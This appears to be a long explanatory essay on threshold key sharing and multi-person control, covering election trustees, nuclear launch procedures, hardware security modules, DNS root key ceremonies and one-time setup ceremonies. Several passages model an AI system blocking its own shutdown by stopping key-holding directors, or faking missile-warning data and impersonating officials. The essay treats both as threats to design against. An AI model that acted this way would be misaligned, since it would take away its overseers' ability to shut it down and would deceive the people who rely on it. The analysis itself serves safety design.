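As heise observed, collusion had seemed a much bigger risk to a group of professional cryptographers than locking themselves out. Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode with a specialist in voting systems, reports that Helios, the voting system the association used, had no k-of-n option. This made it easier to require every key, even though losing one would then prevent decryption. The speakers agreed that a threshold helps when someone loses a key, but warned that setting up the shares is difficult in itself.

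Benaloh and colleagues describe a simpler way for three trustees who can meet in person to set up a 2-of-3 rule. The trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then has two of the three keys, and any two people together have all three.

The association adopted a 2-of-3 rule for the rerun and introduced written procedures for handling keys. One commenter on Schneier's post objected that the new threshold defeats the purpose of the old one, and another proposed 3-of-5. A 3-of-5 threshold suits the association's stated aim better, because two trustees can't open the votes alone, but the votes can still be opened if two keys are lost. It isn't quite as strong against collusion as 3-of-3, since any of ten possible groups of three trustees could open the votes.

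Fear of losing a key can also lead organisers to undo the split. Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a volunteer trustee loses a key, people will probably blame the election's organiser and its technology supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to arrange key generation so that they get copies of every key, even if they don't intend to read anyone's vote. Those copies protect the election if a trustee loses a key, but they also let a thief get every key from the organiser alone.

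### Blocking an action

An attacker who wants to prevent an action instead of causing it needs n − k + 1 holders, the same number whose loss would destroy a secret. Raising the threshold k by one therefore means an attacker needs one more holder to force the action and one fewer to block it.

The attacker also needs less from each holder to block the group than to obtain a share or a false approval. Destroying a holder's share, cutting off the holder's phone or convincing the holder to wait for more information can be enough. Each share already lost reduces the number of holders the attacker must stop. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if one holder has lost a share, the attacker needs to stop only two of the others.

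Suppose a company can shut down an AI system only if all five of its directors enter their shares of a key. To keep running, the system has to stop only one director. If it has an independent 10% chance of stopping each of them, it will prevent the shutdown about 41% of the time. If any three directors can order the shutdown, it has to stop at least three, and its chance is 0.86%. If any one director can order it alone, the system has to stop all five, and its chance is 0.001%.

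A rule that protects well against misuse of a key can thus be a bad rule for a shutdown key. But if one director can act alone, a mistaken or bribed director can shut the system down for no good reason. For most systems that is probably the better risk, because the other directors can restart the system after an unnecessary shutdown, while there may be no remedy if a necessary shutdown fails.

Designers could also make the system stop by default unless the holders keep renewing its permission to run. If each renewal takes four of the five holders, any two can stop the system by refusing, and an attacker who wants it to continue has to get four to renew. However, the system may also stop by accident. If each holder independently misses 5% of renewals, about 2.3% of renewals will fail. A company that loses money each time has a motive to keep spare shares in a drawer, just as an election's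 organisers do.

### Sagan's warning about extra guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire for three reasons: common-mode errors, in which the extra guards fail along with the others or cause them to fail; social shirking; and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks.

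His first reason applies to holders of a secret as well as to guards. Each new guard might help a thief, and may know where the alarms are. If a company goes from five holders to nine but still requires only three shares, an attacker with a 10% chance against each holder has a 5.3% chance of getting the secret, up from 0.86%. Raising the threshold to five fixes this as long as the holders are independent. It doesn't help if the extra holders make a shared failure more likely, for example because the company now needs a central office to manage all their devices. If that raised the shared risk from 2% to 3%, the attacker's overall chance would be 3.1% with nine holders and a threshold of five, compared with 2.8% with five holders and a threshold of three.

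Shirking can make two approvers worse than one. Suppose one careful approver misses 10% of false requests. Two equally careful approvers would together miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches just 60%, together they will miss 16%. Overconfidence can also lead people to put more at risk. A treasurer who trusts a 3-of-5 rule may keep ten times as much money behind it, and the possible loss then grows by a larger factor than the risk of theft falls.

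Don Norman, a design researcher, supported Sagan and went further in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), arguing that many attempts to improve safety and security, including those by experts, weaken the systems they are supposed to protect. The copies of election keys in the Idaho safe are a plausible example, because officials made them to guard against broken devices.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three reasons by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported only two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation of a generic system can show that these effects are possible, but not how strong they are at a real power plant or among the holders of a real key.

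Sagan's argument is also weaker against the first few extra holders than against later ones. With a 2% shared risk, an attacker has an 11.8% overall chance of success against a single holder and a 2.8% chance against a 3-of-5 rule. The shared risk would have to rise to about 11% before five holders were as unsafe as one. Going from five holders to nine lowers the attacker's chance by less than one percentage point, so even a small increase in shared risk or carelessness can cancel the benefit.

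Giving holders different jobs can reduce both shirking and shared failures. If two managers must approve an invoice, one can call the supplier on a number from an old contract while the other checks that the goods have arrived. Neither can assume that someone else is making the same check, and a forged invoice that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

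## How do nuclear forces keep one person from acting alone?

US nuclear weapons must always work when the president authorises their use, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US handbook. As with any threshold, requiring more approvals makes an unauthorised launch less likely but an authorised launch more likely to fail.

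The best-documented example is the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers.

### From order to launch

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch from Delta One, a Cold War control centre that is now a historic site. Combined with more recent accounts, it gives this sequence:

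1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message arrives with the order to launch.
2. The officers open a small red safe that holds two launch keys and a sealed card of authentication codes. The safe has two locks, one for each officer, so neither can open it alone.
3. Both officers compare the codes on the card with those in the message.
4. They enter the number of the chosen war plan and an unlock code, which also came with the message. This enables the missiles, much like cocking a gun.
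5. They strap themselves into their chairs, read the codes back to each other and turn their keys at the same moment. At Delta One the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both.

This produces one launch vote. The missiles also need a second vote, from another crew or from an airborne command post.

The distance between the keys was a weaker safeguard than it looked. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, repeats a story that launch officers independently worked out how to turn both keys alone by fastening a spoon to one and pulling it with a string. Newer consoles seem harder for one person to operate. Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, explains that a crew must now turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which takes four hands.

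### Rogue votes and blocked votes

Both officers in a crew must agree before the crew can vote to launch, and a launch requires votes from at least two of the squadron's five crews. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of winning over each officer, independently of the others. To cause a rogue launch, the attacker must win over both officers in at least two crews, which has about a 0.1% chance. Blocking an ordered launch requires at least one officer in each of four crews, which has about a 0.55% chance. If one crew's vote were enough to launch, the chance of a rogue launch would rise to 4.9%. If all five crews had to vote, the attacker would have a 65% chance of blocking an ordered launch.

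Crews can also cancel an unauthorised launch vote. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) normally require at least two control centres to monitor each missile and be able to inhibit its launch. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must start the inhibit procedure immediately. A crew could misuse this power to block an authorised launch, so the system lets several other crews override it, according to Wiese. If an attacker had compromised every crew in the missile complex, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio.

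A single vote starts a timer, which the Air Force must set to at least 30 minutes to give other crews time to notice and cancel the command. This suggests that a lone vote takes effect if nobody cancels it, which would allow the last surviving crew to retaliate after an attack. An officer told Wiese that one crew can't launch by itself, but that is probably true only while others can notice and cancel the command. If a missile could respond to one control centre and no other centre could monitor and inhibit it, the rules require staff to lock its safety switch by hand or insert safing pins.

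### Two people who can each spot a wrong step

Outside the launch sequence, US forces apply a two-person rule to almost all work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's version requires both people to be cleared, certified and familiar enough with the task to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action.

The two-person rule allows one member of a missile crew to sleep on duty, but both must be awake when the authentication codes are out of their locked container, when the blast door is unsecured, or when they have a visitor, with narrow exceptions for senior commanders. Two people also inspect the tamper seals on critical equipment at every crew change. If all the seals on a component are broken or in doubt, two people must keep it under continuous control until someone restores or replaces the seals.

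A second person is useful only if that person is reliable, so the Department of Defense screens everyone it assigns to nuclear duties. Screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of qualifications and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating the people they have certified and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Wiese reports that the programme looks for both a tendency to launch without an order and a tendency to refuse a real one. Screening out people who might refuse makes it more certain that a real order will be carried out, but it also selects crews who are less likely to question an order.

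The people in this system have often broken its rules. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a nuclear security scholar, alleged that crew members slept on duty long before the rules allowed it and that the Air Force tolerated it. Blair (2015) also cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Many were mechanical failures, so the total is a poor measure of dishonesty, but some were intentional violations of safety rules.

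The cheating scandal of 2014 is more relevant to collusion. During an investigation into drug use, the Air Force discovered that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly certification exams, and it eventually decertified 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. The cheating took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which held about a third of the Air Force's land-based missiles, according to the Stimson Center's *What the Air Force can learn from the nuclear cheating scandal*. Cheating on a test is far from agreeing to fire a missile, but the officers had all passed the screening, and many still broke the rules together or kept quiet about colleagues who did. The calculation above assumes that each person's 10% risk is independent, which is probably untrue of people who train, live and cheat together.

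### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The United States developed these locks because it had stationed many nuclear weapons in allied European countries. Bellovin traces President Kennedy's 1962 order for the locks to fears that a host country might seize the weapons, or that Soviet-bloc troops might overrun a base before anyone could use or remove them.

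*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among the threats the locks address. It quotes a declassified memo supporting Kennedy's order, whose writer expected the equipment to protect against "individual psychotics" and to deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons during high tension or combat.

A remote code is a strong defence against coercion at the base. Guards can't reveal a code they have never known, however badly an attacker threatens them. The attacker has to find whoever has it, probably at a distant headquarters, or break the lock.

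Generals resisted the locks at first, partly because they resented the suggestion that the military couldn't be trusted and partly because they feared the weapons would fail when needed. They accepted the locks once they saw that locked weapons could be stationed closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation was slow, and in 1974, when Greece and Turkey were in conflict, unlocked American weapons were still stationed in at least one of the two countries.

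Some early locks had four-digit mechanical combinations, designed so that two people could each know half. Each person then had only 100 possibilities to try for the other half. Later locks allow a limited number of attempts before permanently disabling the weapon. With a six-digit code and ten attempts, for example, a guesser would have a 1 in 100,000 chance, however fast their computer.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) credits coded locks only with delaying a deliberate unauthorised detonation, so guards and procedures still matter. The Air Force's missile rules also bar any individual, courier team or installation team from having access to a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what they need to enable or launch a weapon. For weapons that allied forces would deliver, an American unit keeps custody until a valid order arrives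 through both NATO and US channels.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Minuteman missiles in the United States also had a coded lock, but Blair claimed in a 2004 essay that the Air Force had made it useless by keeping the code at eight zeros until 1977. He wrote that commanders worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorised one. The House Armed Services Committee asked the military about the claim, and the military replied in January 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

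Blair answered with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 told crews that the eight code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. The 1978 edition added a step in which a crew member enters an unlock code. Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, had decided between those dates to remove the launch enable code from the control centres and send it to crews with the launch order instead, according to the command's official history.

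"Under normal conditions" could describe how the switches were set when not in use, so the phrase doesn't prove Blair's claim. The checklist is better evidence, because a crew that never changed the switches would have launched with them at zero. Blair also remembered the procedure from his own service. The military's reply, as Nextgov quotes it, doesn't explain this evidence, and Blair's account is probably correct.

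According to the official history, the code was kept in the same room as the two officers who needed it until 1977, so even a random number would have given no protection against them. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress for the introduction of real codes, but according to the official history, they were introduced because Strategic Air Command wanted to let one officer sleep on duty and needed something to replace that officer's watchfulness. Once the code was kept elsewhere, missile crews needed someone outside the room to launch, whether or not both officers were awake.

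### Authentic orders and bad orders

Launch crews check that an order is authentic, but they can't check whether it is lawful or wise, or whether the person who gave it was deceived. In *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle explains that officers in an underground bunker have practically no information about why an order was issued. They have to presume that their superiors have already checked it. Having ten officers instead of four authenticate the same message would therefore not stop a bad order that came through the proper channels.

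In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, without consulting anyone, and no adviser can veto the order. To give it, the president reads a code from a plastic card, known as the "biscuit", to a military command centre. The code only proves the president's identity. In *Bruce Blair*, a National Park Service interview, Blair explained that the military holds the codes that unlock and fire the missiles, and that the president's own codes are neither necessary nor sufficient to start a nuclear war. The United States has split the knowledge needed for a launch without splitting the authority to order one. The president can't fire a missile without the military, but the military's job is to carry out the president's lawful orders.

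Defenders of sole authority argue that a president who is warned of an attack may have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond is at risk. They also argue that requiring a second approval could weaken deterrence, since an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating one of the two people. According to Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, officials early in the Cold War also favored sole authority because they saw a single civilian decision-maker as a restraint on generals who might be eager to use the weapons.

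Wellerstein finds this last argument weak, because two civilians could also control the military. He mainly objects to sole authority because any one person can make a terrible decision, and the existing safeguard relies on officers' willingness to disobey. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but disobeying a legal one in wartime can carry the death penalty. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers who would have handled such an order had no obligation to check with either man.

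Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if an order came out of the blue, he would ask what was happening and why the president was calling. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, was also not very worried about a president who suddenly went mad in peacetime, but he saw little protection against one who was erratic during a war. The wartime case seems more dangerous, because an order would be less surprising and easier to justify legally, and officers would have less time to ask questions.

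Knight-Boyle rejects general proposals for a two-person rule at the top. A defence secretary appointed by the president might not be an independent check, a veto for an unelected official could be unconstitutional, and the country might be unable to respond if the second person were dead or unreachable. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, but sees this as a reason to eliminate them. The objection about availability is weaker than the other two. Wellerstein describes a proposal that would require the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but let the president act alone if they couldn't be reached in time. This would restrain a rash president in peacetime without preventing retaliation, although an attacker who could cut off both successors would restore sole authority.

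Russia appears to spread the decision more widely. According to Wellerstein, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case that can authorise a strike, and at least two of them must do so. If any two are enough, this is a 2-of-3 threshold, and the death of one person neither prevents a launch nor gives another sole control. But it isn't publicly known whether the president must be one of the two. If the president's approval is required, an attacker could block a launch by stopping the president alone. If the president can dismiss the other two, their votes are also not fully independent. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same person headed both when Wellerstein was writing.

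### Deceiving the person at the top

An adversary who wanted to cause an American launch could try to forge the president's order, but would need the unlock codes and authentication codes that match the crews' sealed cards. Deceiving the president requires neither, because a president who believes that an attack is under way will give a genuine order, and everyone below will authenticate it correctly.

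The deception most likely to work is probably a false warning of attack, because it leaves no time for the questions Kehler would ask. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, as describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Missiles in silos are easy targets, so a president who waits may lose them, but they can't be recalled once launched.

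The main defence against a forged attack warning is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost immediately, and ground radars can track the missile about ten minutes later. A forger would have to make both show the same false attack. However, the president might decide before the radars can confirm the satellite data. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that officials can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never absolute certainty.

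In 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a public alert about an incoming missile. The military's sensors, an independent source, had detected nothing, but the agency still took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message. A president might have little more than a quarter of that time to make a decision.

Wiese quotes Air Force officers who believe the Minuteman system's age and isolation from outside networks protect it from hackers. Knight-Boyle expects this protection to weaken as the United States modernises its warning and command systems. An AI that broke into those systems could try to fake an attack by altering satellite and radar data together, while impersonating officials who might otherwise raise doubts. It wouldn't need to bribe or threaten any launch officers. Requiring a second person to approve the president's decision would help only if that person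 had other evidence, because the same false data could deceive both leaders.

More time to decide would probably help more than another approver. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking silo-based missiles off alert and giving up the option to launch them on warning. The president could then wait to see whether a reported attack was real. Weaver objects that Minuteman guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that in a crisis the United States and Russia might race to put their missiles back on alert. The first objection applies to the ageing Minuteman, and a replacement could be designed differently. The second is harder to answer, because the side that finished first might be tempted to strike before the other was ready.

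## What do hardware security modules and key ceremonies add?

The people who use a hardware security module (HSM) can't reveal its secret because they never see it. A key ceremony controls who may use the module and lets outsiders check what those people did.

### How a module keeps a key secret

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer in a sealed case. It generates a key from its own source of random numbers and stores the key inside. No command makes it output the key in readable form. When a bank needs a signature, its software sends the module a document, or a short digest of one, and the module returns the signature.

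Many high-security modules are designed to erase the key if a thief tries to open the case. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and the key is stored in memory that goes blank without power. Drilling through the mesh breaks a circuit, and the module wipes the memory. Sensors can trigger the same response to extreme cold, which attackers use to preserve the contents of memory, or to an abnormal voltage, which they use to cause revealing errors.

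Sensitive operations, such as restoring a backup or changing the module's built-in software, usually require several smart cards, for example any three of seven. Depending on the design, a card either identifies one approver or carries a Shamir share of a key that unlocks the module.

A holder under threat can therefore hand over a card but not the key. Someone who extorts three cards still has to reach the module, and an owner who notices in time can cancel the cards and issue new ones without changing the key. Three shares of an ordinary split key would have given the attacker the key. But an attacker who reaches the module with three valid cards can use the key as its owner would.

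If the only copy of a key were inside one module, a hardware fault could destroy it. Owners therefore make encrypted backups that only another module with the right storage key can read. The storage key needs protection too, and many owners split it among a second group of holders.

### What certification covers

FIPS 140-3 is the standard the US and Canadian governments use to certify cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory checks that a module uses approved algorithms correctly, tests itself, separates the roles of its users, and generates and erases keys properly. The laboratory also checks that the module's physical protection meets the requirements of one of four levels. At level 2, tampering must leave visible marks. A level 3 module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover, and a level 4 module must detect a break-in attempt from any direction.

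A certificate applies to particular versions of the hardware and built-in software. It doesn't cover the computers that send requests to the module, the people who carry the cards or the purpose of any request. A level 4 module will sign a fraudulent payment if the bank's own system submits it in the proper form.

Certification can also miss a flaw in the module. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon chips had been generating RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made many of them practical to crack from the public key alone. Some of the affected products had certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Requiring seven smart cards to use such a key would have been no safer than requiring one, because an attacker could recover the key without the cards or the chip.

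### Who controls the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top-level list, the root zone, directs computers to the servers for endings such as .com and .org. Verisign, the company that maintains the list, signs it with a working key that it changes every three months. A longer-lasting root key signs the working keys. These signatures let resolvers, the programs that look up names for users, check that nobody has altered the list. ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) warns that if an attacker broke this chain of signatures, users could end up on malicious sites without realising it.

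ICANN coordinates the domain name system. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Under PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key requires at least seven people in four kinds of role. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out what each of them controls.

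| Role | What the person controls | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Entry to the safe room, together with a witness; the guard key for the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Internal witness | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator | 1 |
| First safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | 1 of 2 |
| Second safe controller | The combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 of 2 |
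| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which holds that officer's smart cards | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery share holder | One share of the storage key that decrypts backups | 5 of 7, for recovery only |

The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Their smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the site. Each officer keeps only a metal key, which opens a box when the administrator also turns the guard key. An attacker who threatened an officer at home could get the metal key but would still have to enter the site. PTI also changes the lock if it learns that someone else may have had the key.

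The cards' PIN adds no protection, because PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. A secret PIN would add little protection against coercion, because an attacker who could extort a metal key could probably extort a PIN too. Officers could also forget a secret PIN.

The recovery holders keep their shares away from PTI's sites, usually in a bank deposit box, and prove once a year that they still have them. An attacker with five of these shares could rebuild the storage key but would have nothing to decrypt, because the encrypted backups stay in the safes at PTI's sites.

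PTI calculates that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people to collude is below one in a million. This is correct if they are dishonest independently of one another. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. With two people in each of the four other roles, the chance that a given role includes at least one dishonest person is 9.75%. Multiplying the chances for all five groups gives about one in three million.

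Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a common-cause failure, such as a false request that all seven people accept, would make the total risk almost 300 times higher.

### A signing ceremony in order

PTI normally holds four ceremonies a year. Each lasts three to four hours, and PTI invites more than three officers in case a flight is late, according to *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, which PTI publishes under the name IANA. The sequence below combines PTI's procedure with a Verisign engineer's account on CircleID, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*.

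1. The administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together and escort the two safe controllers, who each open one safe.
2. Staff take out an HSM and a laptop, and the officers collect their cards from the deposit boxes. The equipment and cards are in numbered bags that show signs of tampering.
3. The administrator starts the laptop from a DVD, so that nobody can have altered its operating system since the last ceremony, and connects it to the HSM. The laptop has no internet connection.
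4. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time to activate it.
5. The administrator plugs in a USB stick with Verisign's request, which contains nine sets of public keys, one for each ten-day slot in the next quarter.
6. Everyone checks that the request is the one Verisign sent.
7. The HSM signs the nine sets. The administrator saves the signatures and switches the HSM off, and staff seal everything in new bags and return it to the safes.

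In step 6, the laptop computes a digest of the request and displays it as 32 words. At one ceremony the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative, who has shown proof of identity and employment, reads aloud the words computed from Verisign's own copy, and the others compare them with the screen. Any change to the request would almost certainly produce different words.

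This check uses a separate channel, because a person brings the words independently of the USB stick. PTI's procedure also lets a Verisign representative whom the participants know read the digest over speakerphone. That would be a weaker check against an AI that could imitate the representative's voice.

Matching words prove that the file came from Verisign unchanged, but not that its contents are right. If an intruder had replaced a working key on Verisign's systems before Verisign made the file, the representative would read out the correct words for a bad request. The officers couldn't recognise a false key by looking at it. The signing program checks that the request follows on from the previous one and that each new key comes with a signature made with the matching private key, but an intruder who controlled Verisign's signing system might pass both checks.

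The ceremony's participants follow a script, and a witness initials the steps and notes the times. PTI publishes the annotated script, the computer logs, the footage from three audit cameras and the laptop's operating system, so an expert who wasn't there can look for a wrong step. It also publishes independent audit reports on its controls, according to *DNSSEC Information*. ICANN points out that other organisations hold comparable events in secret.

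### The 2026 ceremonies and the new root key

The ceremony on 11 February 2026 introduced a backup module called 3W at the California site, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*. PTI's procedure for new modules is to compare the serial numbers of the device and its sealed bag with numbers that the manufacturer sends separately. Anyone who swapped the module in transit would have to fake both serial numbers.

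PTI must also ensure that nobody can recover keys from old modules. On 12 August it destroyed modules 5W and 6W, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* includes a certificate that their critical components no longer exist. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the destruction of two Virginia modules at the April ceremony.

At the August ceremony, staff also prepared for a change of root key due on 11 October. According to the logs, they signed one set of keys for going ahead and three more for delaying the change or backing out. If something had gone wrong in October, Verisign could have switched to another set without waiting for seven people to meet again.

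Replacing the root key is slow because resolvers all over the world store a copy of its public half, and no higher key exists to sign the new one. The old key signs it instead, and a resolver that updates automatically accepts the new key after seeing it for 30 days. PTI generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025. A resolver that still lacks the new key when the old one stops signing can no longer look up names.

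Measurements before the rollover gave conflicting estimates of how many resolvers were ready. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one. *Rolling the root key* (APNIC, 2026) tested users instead. It found in April that, among users whose resolvers check signatures, under 20% appeared to have resolvers with the new key, but it considered this result improbable and the test unreliable.

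The change took place on schedule at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The low figure was almost certainly wrong, because failures would have been widespread if most users had lacked the new key.

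The old key will remain valuable to a thief for a while. PTI will revoke it on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it in April. Revocation doesn't reach every resolver. Wessels and Arends found that in July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the first root key, which PTI revoked in 2019. A thief with a surviving copy of that key could probably still deceive them, so PTI has good reason to destroy old keys and not just stop using them.

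Changing the root key eventually makes a stolen copy of the whole key useless, which refreshing the shares doesn't do. But this takes years. IANA aims to change the key every three years, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and the last key signed the root zone for eight years.

### When nobody could open the safe

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the two safes had failed. The ceremony couldn't have gone ahead even if every holder had been present and willing. Locksmiths had to drill the safe open, and PTI held the ceremony on 16 February. The delay did no harm because the signatures were for the quarter beginning in April.

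Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Several mailed their deposit-box keys to PTI in sealed bags and watched remotely. PTI signed nine months' worth of working keys at that ceremony, and another nine months' worth at the next one in February 2021, so that it could hold ceremonies less often.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows it to drill open the officers' deposit boxes on camera if they can't attend or send their keys in time. If PTI can't use either site, it can generate a temporary root key in another module. PTI can therefore sign without the officers, so an attacker who wants to stop the root zone from working gains little by threatening them.

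The same procedure means the officers don't have a firm veto over PTI. Without them, the chance of finding enough dishonest people rises from about one in three million to one in 11,000, assuming, as PTI does, a 5% dishonesty rate. The remaining protection is that drilling leaves evidence. PTI's policy describes "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the root key as completely unacceptable. The bags, cameras and outside witnesses are better at exposing misuse than at preventing it.

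### What the holders have to trust

An HSM carries out any command that comes with enough valid cards. PTI's policy limits the validity of each root-key signature to 21 days, but the signing program and the people in the room enforce that limit, not the HSM. Seven people who met secretly and used their own software could probably sign a false working key with a signature that stays valid for much longer.

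The holders also depend on the manufacturer, because they can't see inside the module. This dependence has already led PTI to abandon a new root key, generated in 2023, because the modules were reaching the end of their manufacturer's support. PTI switched to another supplier and started again. Its policy now accepts modules that meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, or are still under review, but requires level 4 for modules certified under the older FIPS 140-2. The new supplier's modules therefore have to meet a lower standard of physical protection, though a thief would still have to get through the safes to attack one.

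Whoever writes and runs the script has a lot of power too. Officers check that the laptop ran the expected program by comparing its digest with a published one, and most rely on other experts to have read the code. If something unexpected happens, the administrator consults the internal witness but decides alone what to do. An attacker might find it easier to create a plausible fault and suggest a fix than to win over three officers.

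IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the holders' names, countries and roles. IANA also announces ceremonies months ahead, so an attacker can find out whom to approach and when they are likely to be travelling. Publishing the names lets the internet community judge whether the holders are independent. It is probably the right choice for a key whose value depends on public trust, especially as an officer has only a metal key to give up, but it would be a worse choice if each holder kept a usable share at home.

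### Destroying the cards

A ceremony can also remove the holders. Apple stores protected copies of many customers' passwords, which a customer who has lost every device can recover with a device passcode. HSMs check the passcode and destroy the record after ten wrong attempts, a limit similar to the one on some nuclear locks.

That protection depends on the limit of ten attempts. Anyone who could change the modules' built-in software could remove the limit and have a computer try all one million six-digit passcodes. According to Apple's security guide, the company has destroyed the administrator cards that allowed such changes. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said at a 2016 conference that Apple had put the cards through a blender.

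No threat, bribe, court order or AI deception can now make an Apple employee use those cards. Apple had to destroy the cards before anyone demanded them, since doing so afterwards could have been a crime. It also can no longer repair the modules' software, so if someone finds a serious flaw, it will have to move its customers' records to new modules.

Outsiders have to take Apple's word that nobody kept a duplicate card. Destroying the cards blocks one route to the passwords, but a company is still worth coercing if it can change another part of the system. Apple writes the software on its customers' phones, so a government that can't use the modules might instead order an update that captures passcodes before they reach the modules.

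This method suits a power that nobody should ever use again, but not a key for shutting down an AI system, because people might need that key one day.

### Ceremonies that need only one honest participant

Some systems need a secret only once, to create public numbers that everyone uses afterwards. One example is Zcash, a digital currency that hides payment details. Anyone who knew the secret behind its original public numbers could have counterfeited coins without detection. Six participants therefore generated the numbers jointly in 2016, so that an attacker would have needed the secret contributions of all six.

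A small version can use the same arithmetic as Feldman's check on shares, with powers of 8 modulo 103. Suppose three contributors pick the secret numbers 5, 3 and 4. The first raises 8 to the power of 5 and publishes the result, 14. The second raises 14 to the power of 3 and publishes 66. The third raises 66 to the power of 4 and publishes 76. The joint secret is 5 · 3 · 4 = 60, or 9 modulo 17, and 8⁹ is also 76 modulo 103. Real ceremonies use enormous numbers, publish many powers of the secret, and make each contributor prove that they built on the previous result.

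Everyone then deletes their number. If even one person really does, the others can't calculate the joint secret without solving the discrete logarithm problem. Threatening that person later achieves nothing, because the number no longer exists.

Adding contributors to this kind of ceremony doesn't involve the usual trade-off between theft and loss, because nobody will need the secret again. Ethereum, a large blockchain network, collected more than 141,000 contributions for its KZG ceremony in 2023. If each contributor independently had a 99.9% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all were dishonest would be less than 1 in 10⁶¹.

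Shared software makes the real risk higher than that. If most contributors used the same web page and it generated predictable numbers, an attacker could work out thousands of contributions at once. One sound contribution from different software would still protect the secret.

A key ceremony with a flawed method can fail even if every participant is honest. In 2018, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash discovered that the scheme used in its 2016 ceremony had produced extra numbers that should have stayed secret. Anyone who understood the flaw could have used those numbers to counterfeit coins, even if all six participants had deleted their secrets. The company replaced the scheme later that year and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

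PTI can't protect the root key in this way because it has to sign new working keys every quarter. If the root key had 141,000 contributors and one of them deleted an essential part, nobody could sign again. A secret that people intend to withhold from an AI, or use against one, has the same problem. Enough holders have to keep their shares for the secret to remain usable, and an attacker can threaten them for as long as they do.

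## What happens when several holders are threatened?

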